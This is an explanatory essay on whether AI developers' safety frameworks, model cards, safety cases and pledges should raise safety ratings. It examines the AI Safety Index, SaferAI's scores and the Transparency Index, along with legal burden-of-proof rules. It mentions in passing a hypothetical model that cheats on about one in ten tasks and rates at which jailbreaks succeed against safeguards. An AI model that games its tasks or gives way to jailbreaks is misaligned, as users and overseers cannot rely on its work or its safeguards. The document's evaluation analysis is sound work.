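# Whether documentation and governance claims should raise an AI system's safety rating

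## What a safety rating claims and where documents enter it

A safety rating is a published grade, score or level that records a rater's judgement of how safe an AI system or its developer is. Buyers, journalists and officials use such ratings because few of them can test a large AI model themselves. Raters look at how the system behaves in tests and in use, and they read what the developer has written about its own policies, structures and intentions. Rating schemes differ in how they treat this written material, and the main dispute is whether good documents are a reason to give a higher grade.

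Suppose a company called Larkfield has an eighty-page safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The framework sets numerical thresholds and names the executive who must stop a release. Larkfield also has a board safety committee and a whistleblowing policy that employment lawyers admire, and it has signed every voluntary pledge in the industry. Outside testers find that one in fifteen jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) succeeds against its current model, and that the model cheats on about one in ten ordinary tasks. Both figures are average for the field.

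One rater might give Larkfield a B because the company is plainly serious about safety, while another might give it a C because its model merits a C. They could agree on every fact about Larkfield and still disagree about the grade, partly because one thinks it should describe the company and the other thinks it should describe the model.

### Process evidence and direct evidence

Process evidence is about how a developer works or says it works, while direct evidence is about how the system itself behaves. A whistleblowing policy is process evidence because it describes how a company will treat employees who report a danger. A pledge is also process evidence, but it is weak because it describes conduct that has not happened yet. A red-team result is direct evidence because it reports what people found when they deliberately attacked the system to expose its failures. An incident log, which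 records occasions when the system caused harm or nearly did, is also direct evidence, but a short log may mean either that the system is safe or that the company records few incidents.

Some public records rest on direct evidence alone, so a company's promises don't affect the results. Researchers at the testing company Gray Swan write their own benchmarks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run new models on them and publish the results for each model. In the November 2026 reports, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking those of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

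A model card is harder to classify because it can contain direct evidence as well as description. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages, with nine sections, to accompany a trained model. Some sections describe the model, including who built it and for what purpose. Others report measurements, which they recommended breaking down by groups of people. The example card for a smile detector gave error rates by age and gender, which showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than other groups.

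Today's cards have the same mixture at much greater length. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original template has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations, so developers arrange that part as they see fit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the company's training process, crowd workers and release decisions alongside tests of safeguards and honesty. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages, according to a review titled *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The card also gives a third element, the developer's own verdict. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

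Whether a model card should raise a rating depends on its parts, which a rater has to assess separately. The test results are direct evidence, the account of the release process is process evidence, and the verdict is an opinion from an interested party.

Even then, a test result in a card is direct evidence that rests on the developer's word. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, doubted that standard formats would soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended outside audits and adversarial testing as well. A rater can record what a piece of evidence is about separately from who vouches for it. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) do this in *AgentStripes*, a rating scheme for AI agents, which are programs that plan and act through software tools. Assessors rate the strength of each of 40 capabilities, such as keeping a run within limits,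 from 0 to 3. A separate evidence level shows what the rating is based on, ranging from documentation through code and recorded runs to independent testing. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation gets a 3 for strength and a low mark for evidence.

### Safety frameworks and assurance cases

Safety frameworks and assurance cases also come up throughout the debate. A safety framework is a policy for the whole organisation that covers all its most advanced systems. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system has a stated property. A safety case is an assurance case in which that property is safety. Engineers have long used safety cases in aviation and nuclear power.

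*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example. The claim is that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which the paper defines, for illustration, as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries. The evidence includes capability evaluations, a report from outside red-teamers, and a forecast of how far later improvements might raise the model's abilities.

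A safety case is still a document, and usually the developer writes it. Its advantage over a card or a policy is that the developer must explain why the evidence supports the claim, so a reviewer can check each step for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim, the evidence, or the link between them. Critics think safety cases can create false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. AI developers made limited use of safety cases in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and experts still disagreed about how well they suit general-purpose systems.

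### Four things a document can show

Suppose Larkfield's framework contains a promise to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons before release, and to hold back any model that crosses a threshold. A rater could establish four different facts about this promise:

1. The text exists.
2. The text is well designed.
3. Larkfield follows it.
4. Following it makes the system safer.

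Checking whether a company has published a safety framework takes a minute. Judging whether its commitments are good requires reading it carefully to see whether the thresholds are measurable, whether somebody has the authority to stop a release, and what happens if the tests are inconclusive. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) turns risk-management practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into specific criteria, scores companies' frameworks against them, and explains each score so that others can repeat the exercise. A high score means the commitments are good on paper.

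A rater cannot establish the third fact by reading documents, and needs records, interviews or access to find out whether Larkfield ran the tests on this model, at the promised time, and would have acted on a bad result. A company can have a well-written policy and still act in ways that defeat it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers, uses separate indicators for whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. It rated the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable, but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

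The fourth fact matters most to users, and it can be false even when the company is honest. Larkfield might run every promised test and find nothing because the tests are too easy, or release a dangerous model because it set the threshold too high. Buhl and colleagues therefore hold that a developer making a safety case must prove that it kept to its framework and also justify the framework, by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release in the way the developer proposes.

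There is less evidence for the items further down the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their risk management under a voluntary G7 scheme. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the world. A rater who works from published material will therefore know much about whether policies exist and read well, but little about whether they operate or help. The risk is that points for having well-written policies will count towards a grade that the public takes as a statement about whether those policies help.

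### Rating a system and rating a developer

Whether Larkfield deserves a B or a C also depends on whether the rater is assessing a system or its developer. A system rating covers one product or, in a strict scheme, one version of it. An AgentStripes level, for example, applies to one release of an agent and lapses when the developer releases another. A developer rating covers an organisation across all its models and, by implication, future ones. When Naik and colleagues sorted existing maturity and governance schemes by what they assess, they found only two that graded the individual agent and a larger group that graded companies or their development processes.

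The role of governance depends on what the rating covers. If it covers how responsibly Larkfield conducts itself, the company's safety committee is part of what the rater is measuring. The rater should still find out whether the committee does anything, but need not draw any conclusion about the model. If the rating covers Larkfield's model, the committee is only indirect evidence. It improves the model's safety if its members hear about bad test results, have the power to delay a release, use that power, and give the engineers time to fix the fault. Any of these conditions may fail, and the rater usually cannot see whether they hold.

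A company's letter grade for "safety" is easy to read as a rating of its products. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned business buyers that the Index works better as a benchmark of vendors' governance than as a ranking of products, and that a strong governance score does not show how well a model will resist attacks in a specific deployment.

The boundary is less clear for models that a developer runs on its own servers. Part of their safety depends on what the developer does after release, such as watching for misuse, filtering requests and repairing faults. A tester can get direct evidence about the filter by attacking it. The speed with which Larkfield's staff would respond to a new kind of attack is a matter of process, but it affects users as surely as the filter does. Lee and colleagues note that unexpected behaviour can emerge after deployment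 and that suppliers can change a model without notice to the businesses that depend on it, so a test result can go out of date. They propose that reviewers of a safety case check both that the evidence is authentic and that the controls remain effective over time.

A rater can give Larkfield a B for the company and a C for the model without contradiction, but a rater who publishes only a model grade has to decide whether the framework may change that grade, and in which direction.

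### Three candidate rules

Imagine a scale of 100 points on which the model's test results earn 50 and Larkfield's documents earn 90.

Under **additive scoring**, the rater adds points for process evidence to the points for direct evidence, or averages the two. With equal weights, Larkfield gets 70. The best short reason for this rule is that tests cover a small part of what a model might do, and a developer's habits provide information about the rest.

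Under the **disqualifier-only rule**, good process evidence can never raise a rating, but missing evidence, false evidence or broken commitments can lower or cap it. A cap is the highest rating a system may receive while a stated defect remains. Larkfield gets 50, or less if it turns out to have skipped the tests it promised. The rule treats evidence this way because a careless company can publish the same text as a careful one, so the text does little to tell them apart, while a broken promise does help to distinguish them. In this strict form, the rule is a proposal that combines ideas from law, safety engineering and the study of ratings.

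Under conditional credit, process evidence may raise a rating by a limited amount once an independent party has confirmed that the process operates. If the limit is 5 points, Larkfield stays at 50 until an auditor has seen the framework at work, and may then reach 55. The argument for this is that someone who watches a process operate is observing actual conduct, and that the process may protect users from faults that appear after testing.

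Working schemes may not match any of these exactly. Under Naik and colleagues' scheme, an agent can earn up to two of seven stripes through documentation and code, without outside confirmation. To earn more, it must show its safety behaviours in actual runs. When they applied the scheme to 30 public agents using only code and documentation, 17 earned one stripe and one earned two. They could not settle a level for the other 12 because the language models acting as judges had not seen the necessary files.

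## How current AI ratings give credit for documents

The Future of Life Institute is a real counterpart to the rater who gave Larkfield a B for being serious about safety. The Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Index combines documents with other evidence, but two other schemes, one from the nonprofit SaferAI and one from university researchers, grade only what companies write or disclose.

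### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Institute's staff first compile a sheet of evidence for each indicator. For the summer edition, they gathered system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark scores and press reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent out a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. Each reviewer then gave every company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The Institute turned the letters into numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averaged the six domains to get the overall grade.

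Under this additive scoring, good documents raise the grade and no fault caps it, so a high mark in one domain can make up for a low one in another. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing counts toward the same average as its D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers can mark a company down for bad conduct within a domain, as they did with Meta over its non-disparagement agreement. But nobody outside the panel can tell how much a particular policy or signature contributed, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

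### What the 37 indicators reward

One way to gauge the role of documents is to sort the Index's indicators by what their definitions require for a good score. An indicator credits a text if the company only has to publish, sign or say something. It credits a practice if the company has to do something more, such as giving outside testers access before a release. It measures behaviour if the result depends on how the company's models act in tests or in use. Where a definition mixes these, the larger part decides the category. By this count, 17 indicators credit texts, 15 credit practices and 5 measure behaviour.

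| Domain | Texts | Practices | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **15** | **5** |

All four safety-framework indicators count as texts because scores in that domain depend on what companies have published. In the information-sharing domain, a company can earn credit for signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, or returning the Institute's survey. The behavioural indicators are four sets of safety benchmarks and the record of serious incidents.

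Some of these assignments are debatable. The indicator on incident reporting covers track records as well as commitments, and the one on company structure covers legal arrangements, which are more than documents but not quite conduct. Moving the most doubtful cases would leave 15 to 20 indicators in the first column. The last column stays short on any reading. The Institute describes the whole current-harms domain as covering demonstrated outcomes, but counting all nine of its indicators as behaviour would still put less than a quarter of the total in that column.

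How the domain grades are averaged matters as much as the number of indicators. All five behavioural indicators belong to one domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall grade, while the two domains that consist almost entirely of texts make up a third. A company that raised its information-sharing grade from F to B and changed nothing else would gain half a point overall, nearly twice the gap between OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01).

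Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C- for current harms, while Meta got a D-. Overall, Meta finished above both, with a D+ to their D-, because it did better on risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. That may be a fair ranking of the companies' conduct, but it reverses their order in the only domain that tests their models.

Four of the nine companies have published no safety framework, but reviewers still gave them some credit in that domain for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic.

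Reviewers also learn about practices largely from documents. In the risk-assessment domain, the Institute asks them to consider tests companies have run and disregard promises, but the evidence that a company ran a test usually comes from its own system card. A company gets credit under the domain's main indicator for testing, whatever the tests find. For example, Meta reported that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, reached the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Under that indicator, the report counts in Meta's favour as evidence that it tests for dangers.

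The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also reports, among its main findings, that public messaging at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverges so far from conduct that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what the companies do. Reviewers for the previous edition, from December 2025, had already pointed to a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. These findings are hard to reconcile with a grading method in which a better framework earns a better grade even if the company doesn't follow it.

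The Institute presents the Index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI, but its summary also says that Mistral came last "on safety", and readers simplify further. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) opens by saying that independent experts consider Anthropic the safest AI company in the world. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic's chatbot is the safest one to use, although the grade is for the company. The grade can also remain in use after the company releases another model. The reviewers looked at evidence on Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the Index came out in July.

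### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, which studies risk management, devised the four indicators in the Index's safety-frameworks domain and shared its evidence with the Institute. The Institute's reviewers did their own scoring. SaferAI also publishes its own ratings. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* introduced them as scores out of five for how well developers implement risk management, and rated every company far below the level that would count as strong. For that first version, the raters used everything a company had made public, including system cards and research papers.

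SaferAI has since narrowed its assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies on their safety frameworks alone. They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a card may record something a company did once, and that counting other documents would favour companies that publish a great deal. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

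The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 51%. The gap between this hypothetical company and the median was widest in governance, at 75% to 20%. This may be because risk committees and auditors are familiar from banking and aviation, but few AI developers have written them into their frameworks. None of the twelve companies set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

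Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit involvement: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Internal auditors are employees who check a company's controls independently of the people who run them. Microsoft did best on this criterion, with 50%. A zero means that the framework does not mention internal audit. Amazon may well employ auditors who examine its AI work and still score zero.

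High scores need the same care. Stelling and colleagues note that they can assess whether a commitment is present but not whether it is good, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything. The wording of their scale makes this easy to forget, because a score of 75% means that a criterion's implementation "appears thorough", although the raters saw only the text of the framework.

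The way a framework is drafted can make a large difference to its score. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses its role and publishes its reasons for each score, so readers can check for favouritism. But the result fits the simpler explanation that a company scores better when it knows what a good framework should contain. Companies outside the five leading developers got the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that ambitious commitments may be easier to publish for a company under less pressure to carry them out.

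SaferAI's scoring is additive, but it includes no direct evidence to add the document points to. It also doesn't require outside confirmation, as conditional credit would, because a framework earns points for promising an external audit before one has taken place. That is reasonable for grading a document, but it would be a mistake to read Anthropic's 34% as a measure of Claude's safety, or to conclude that Claude is about four times as safe as Cohere's models. Larkfield's framework would score higher than most of the twelve on several criteria, but that wouldn't make its model any harder to jailbreak.

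### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates disclosure, not safety, and does not claim otherwise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it afterwards. The indicators include whether the company discloses how much water it used in training, how it organises its staff, and which five enterprises use the model most.

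Some indicators do concern risk. For example, one gives credit to developers that evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed the results at release. Alarming results earn the same credit as reassuring ones. That is sensible in a transparency index, because penalizing bad news would discourage disclosure, but it means that the total can't indicate how dangerous a model is. Transparency can also conflict with safety. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) earns credit for openness, but it also makes it easier for users to train the safeguards away. The AI Safety Index assesses, among other things, whether developers protect against this.

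IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The average was about 40. Anthropic, which came first in the separate AI Safety Index, was in a middle group that averaged 36. IBM's score means only that it answered nearly all the questions, so a buyer who mistook this for a safety ranking would wrongly conclude that IBM's models are the safest on the market.

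A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into reporting. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and compiled the information for six that did not. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The previous edition, in 2024, was the first to ask for such reports, and the average score rose from 37 to 58, largely because companies published information they had previously kept private. The higher scores were justified because disclosure had improved, but the companies' models need not have changed.

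The Index adds points for each disclosure, but none of the three rules applies to it as it stands, because it makes no claim about safety that the documents could raise or lower. Its scoring would be additive in the full sense only if someone else averaged these points into a safety grade.

Disclosure can still help a rater who wants direct evidence. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised questions. A rater could use the information to decide how much to trust a test result without giving the developer points for disclosing it.

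### Why raters give documents credit

Raters who credit documents usually justify doing so by pointing to the shortage of other evidence. Companies control what they disclose, and the Future of Life Institute chose indicators on which public information could show meaningful differences between them. It therefore left out spending on the security of model weights, which companies rarely reveal, even though someone who stole a model could bypass every safeguard its developer had put in place. It included signatures and public statements because they were easy to observe. But a shortage of evidence is a reason to be less certain about a grade or to leave part of it blank, and it doesn't make the available documents more informative.

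A second reason is that documents allow comparison. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposed seven criteria and six grades so that outsiders could compare frameworks in detail and find where each could improve. Comparison also makes it harder for a company to call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. But the ranking depends on what the raters choose to read. SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework was more explicit. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers evidence beyond frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

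Companies in different countries are even harder to compare. American developers tend to publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers work under binding rules, official standards and draft laws. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules to reduce the bias this difference creates, and notes that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect those rules rather than the companies' own safety leadership.

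Raters also hope that public grades will push companies to do better. Alaga and colleagues wanted to encourage a "race to the top", and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The evidence from the Transparency Index is mixed. Every company assessed in both 2023 and 2024 disclosed something new in the second year, but in 2025 the average score fell from 58 back to about 40. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid a very low rank and see little to gain from a high one.

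When ratings do put pressure on companies, they improve whatever earns points. A transparency score encourages disclosure, and a framework score encourages better frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues accept that it may also encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. These scores can have the same effects without being added to a safety grade. SaferAI, for example, can press companies to write better frameworks by publishing a framework score on its own.

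A document may carry more weight if it is legally enforceable. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. A company that can be fined for breaking its commitments has more reason to keep them, and perhaps to make fewer. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is still unclear what would count as a violation, so a rater can't yet assume that the threat of a fine makes a written commitment reliable.

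The Index's caveats support the main argument for additive scoring, which is that tests cover too little. The Future of Life Institute calls benchmark performance a floor, one of its reviewers said that passing the benchmarks shows only basic functionality, and several reviewers noted that companies with strong scores had products linked to serious harm. A rater who ignored all the documents would have only a handful of benchmarks and an incomplete list of incidents. This limited evidence is a good reason to distrust a high test score. But the rater would also need evidence that companies with better documents have safer models to justify raising a low or average score, and none of these three schemes is designed to test that.

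## Deciding who has to prove what

A rater who lacks that evidence still has to publish something, and the result depends on who had to supply the proof. Courts have the same problem, because a judge has to decide a case even when the evidence is thin, so they place a burden of proof on one side. The phrase covers several rules with different functions, and each has a counterpart in a rating.

### Burdens, standards and presumptions

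The burden of producing evidence is the duty to bring enough evidence to make a question worth deciding. A party that has this duty and brings no evidence loses before the decision-maker weighs any. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so whoever bears it loses if the matter stays in doubt. The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker has to be. In most American civil cases, a claim has to be more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

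Under a presumption, once a party proves one fact, the court accepts a second fact as true unless the other side brings evidence against it. For example, courts commonly presume that a letter arrived if the sender proves they mailed it to the right address. In US federal civil cases, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of producing evidence. If the recipient testifies that no letter came, a sender who started with the burden of persuasion must still convince the court that it arrived.

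Suppose a rater gives a C only to models on which fewer than one in ten jailbreaks succeed. Testers try 60 jailbreaks on Larkfield's model and 4 succeed, the same one in fifteen as before. If the rater began with no view about the true rate, and each attempt was independent of the others, there is about a 74% chance that the true rate is below one in ten. Larkfield gets its C if it only has to show that this is more likely than not, but doesn't if it has to show it with 95% confidence. If a critic instead has to show with 95% confidence that the rate is one in ten or higher, the critic fails and Larkfield keeps the C.

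The test results are the same each time, and only the burden and the standard change. With 600 attempts and 40 successes, the chance that the rate is below one in ten would be over 99%, and Larkfield would get its C under any of these rules. The burden of persuasion matters only while there is doubt, so a developer who finds it too hard to meet can often make it easier by paying for more tests.

A burden of proof also needs a definite claim. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as having four parts: objectives the system must meet to be safe enough, a scope within which the case holds, arguments, and evidence. A demand that Larkfield prove its model "safe" has no objective or scope, and no developer could meet it. Larkfield could meet a demand to show that fewer than one in ten of a given set of jailbreaks succeed against the current version with its filters on.

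### Where an untested system starts

If Larkfield releases a new model that nobody has tested, the rater could treat it as unsafe, treat it as average or leave it unrated.

Treating an untested system as unsafe puts the full burden of persuasion on Larkfield, which then gains nothing by avoiding tests. But a published F looks like a finding. A buyer can't tell whether testers broke the model or never tried, and a developer whose model tested badly gets the same grade as one that refused testing. Giving a zero for missing information is accurate only when the score describes what a document says, as with SaferAI's zeros for internal audit.

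A published rule that starts untested systems at an average rating puts the burden of persuasion on critics, who have the least access to the system, even though the rule seems more neutral. It also rewards developers who expect bad results for avoiding tests. A model that would score 30 out of 100 in testing keeps a 50 until someone tests it. If the developers of better models submit them for testing, the remaining untested models will be worse than the average rating they receive. Starting at average may still be sensible for a private forecast, since most new models resemble existing ones.

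Leaving the model unrated imposes a burden of producing evidence, because a model without tests gets no grade. Naik and colleagues did something close to this with the 12 agents whose level they could not settle. However, readers may mistake a missing grade for a clean record, and a developer may prefer no grade to a D. A rater can reduce these problems by listing what is missing and stating that an unrated model doesn't satisfy a buyer who requires a C. This seems the best of the three options because it distinguishes missing evidence from bad results without letting developers benefit from the missing evidence.

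The starting point also affects how much documents are worth. Under additive scoring, Larkfield gets 90 points for its documents. If the rater counts the missing tests as zero, the untested model gets 45. If the rater counts them as average, it gets 70, the same as Larkfield's tested model. If the rater averages only the available scores, it gets 90. An additive scheme therefore needs a minimum amount of direct evidence before it grades a model, however much weight its designers think documents deserve.

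### Proposals to put the burden on AI developers

Several public bodies have argued that developers should supply the proof. Under the Biden administration, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, took this position in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). It recommends that those who release AI systems be responsible for proving, throughout each system's life, that the system performs as claimed and in a trustworthy manner. It also quotes a framework from the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC that would require companies to prove their products are not harmful.

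Having to prove its own claims is a different burden for a developer from having to prove that its product is harmless. The developer can reduce the first burden by claiming less, but the second requires it to meet an objective that someone else sets.

The main objection to requiring proof is its cost. NTIA considered voluntary certification by independent bodies and stricter pre-release licensing. It judged that compulsory certification of every AI system would be impractical, and that the benefits of advance proof had to be balanced against keeping the market open to newcomers. OpenAI told the agency that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Engine, which represents startups, warned that licensing could become a "regulatory moat" around established companies. A rating scheme has a milder version of this problem, since a startup may be unable to afford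 the tests needed for a grade. Letting startups submit policies instead wouldn't help much, because large companies can also afford more policy staff.

The usual reason for putting the burden of proof on developers anyway is that they have the evidence and can act on it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticises the freedom of large developers to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. Those businesses often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee concluded that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. This view is about duties more than proof, since Parliament could impose such a duty and still require an injured person to prove that the developer had breached it.

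The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) comes closer to a burden of proof. It lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. The committee treats providing evidence and having it checked as separate needs, listing both the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release" and the lack of independent verification of safety claims as gaps. It also suggests that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary, alongside targeted regulation, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

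Requiring evidence before release would achieve little without some of the other items on the list. The UK has no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds, so there is no settled standard for the evidence to meet. Officials have no statutory power to examine models, and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, relies on companies' cooperation. Officials also can't restrict or halt a release when the evidence falls short. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept. A private rater who decides that one successful jailbreak in ten is tolerable is making a small decision of the same kind, and ought to publish the threshold and the reasons for it.

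In September, the Business Committee's questions for companies included whether developers should decide which models need independent testing or whether the law should require testing before release (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI safety, including that independent experts, perhaps working inside the labs, should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed its report, but pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

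Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation, and they are not law. The redactions are a more immediate problem for a rater, because a company can't meet a burden of production with evidence it withholds, even if it has good reasons for secrecy.

None of these proposals settles whether a developer could meet its burden of proof partly with policies and procedures. Other areas of law have had to decide how much weight to give a company's own paperwork, and American law has several rules that give bad paperwork more effect than good.

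### Rules under which bad paperwork counts for more

Suppose someone sues Larkfield in a US federal court and offers an internal email in which a Larkfield engineer wrote that the model's filters were failing. The court can admit the email as evidence that they were failing, because it is the opposing party's own statement. If Larkfield offers an email in which the same engineer wrote that the filters worked well, the email is generally hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The court will exclude it unless an exception applies.

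This apparent precedent for the disqualifier-only rule rests on different reasoning. According to the drafters' notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's statements are admissible against it because of how adversarial trials work, and no guarantee of their reliability is required. Hearsay is suspect mainly because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made the statement, an objection Larkfield can't reasonably raise about its own statements. Larkfield may also call the engineer to testify, under oath and subject to cross-examination, that the filters worked. The rule therefore lets the company present favourable evidence in a form its opponent can test, which is closer to conditional credit than to a ban.

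The exception for routine business records is another example. A company can use its own records in its favour if someone with knowledge made them at or near the time of the events, and if the business regularly kept such records. The other side can still get them excluded by showing that their source or preparation makes them untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement that its train driver, who had since died, had given two days after a collision at a level crossing. The Supreme Court held that the statement didn't qualify, because such reports were primarily useful in litigation and not in running a railway.

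A rater can make a similar distinction between Larkfield's records. Engineers use the log of failed safety tests to decide what to repair, so an error in it would cause them trouble. The eighty-page framework has outside readers, including raters, and Larkfield's staff may not notice if a paragraph of it is untrue. The log therefore deserves more trust, although a company that knows raters will read its logs may start writing them for raters too.

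Product liability law has a different asymmetry. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary that many state courts follow, treats breaking a safety regulation as proof of a defect in claims over a product's design or warnings, but treats compliance only as evidence against one. A heater without a cut-off switch that a regulation requires is defective with respect to the risk that the regulation was meant to reduce. If the heater has the switch, a jury may consider this in the manufacturer's favour but may still find the design defective. Regulations often set minimum requirements, and a manufacturer may know about a danger that the regulator has not yet dealt with.

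Compliance therefore carries some weight, contrary to the strict disqualifier-only rule. Some states give it more. In Texas, a manufacturer that complied with the relevant mandatory federal safety standard is presumed not liable, but an injured person can rebut that presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the company misled the regulator. The comparison with AI documents is also imperfect. A judge who gives weight to compliance is mostly considering facts about the product, such as the heater's cut-off switch, and a company's whistleblowing policy is much less directly connected to the product.

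Drug law is the closest match. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is "adulterated" and can be kept off the market if its manufacturer doesn't follow current good manufacturing practice, which covers such things as equipment, hygiene and records. The government doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the drug itself. Following good manufacturing practice is necessary for approval, but it doesn't prove that a drug works. For that, the Act requires substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies, including clinical trials.

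Even here, good process has some value as evidence. The Food and Drug Administration gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. The regulator can rely on such a small sample partly because sound manufacturing makes the rest of the batch likely to match it. Good practice is therefore evidence that the tablets are the approved drug, but not that the drug lowers anyone's blood pressure. Similarly, careful version control at Larkfield could support the claim that customers are using the model that testers examined, but it would not help a rater judge how often jailbreaks work on that model.

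### Rules that give credit for good process

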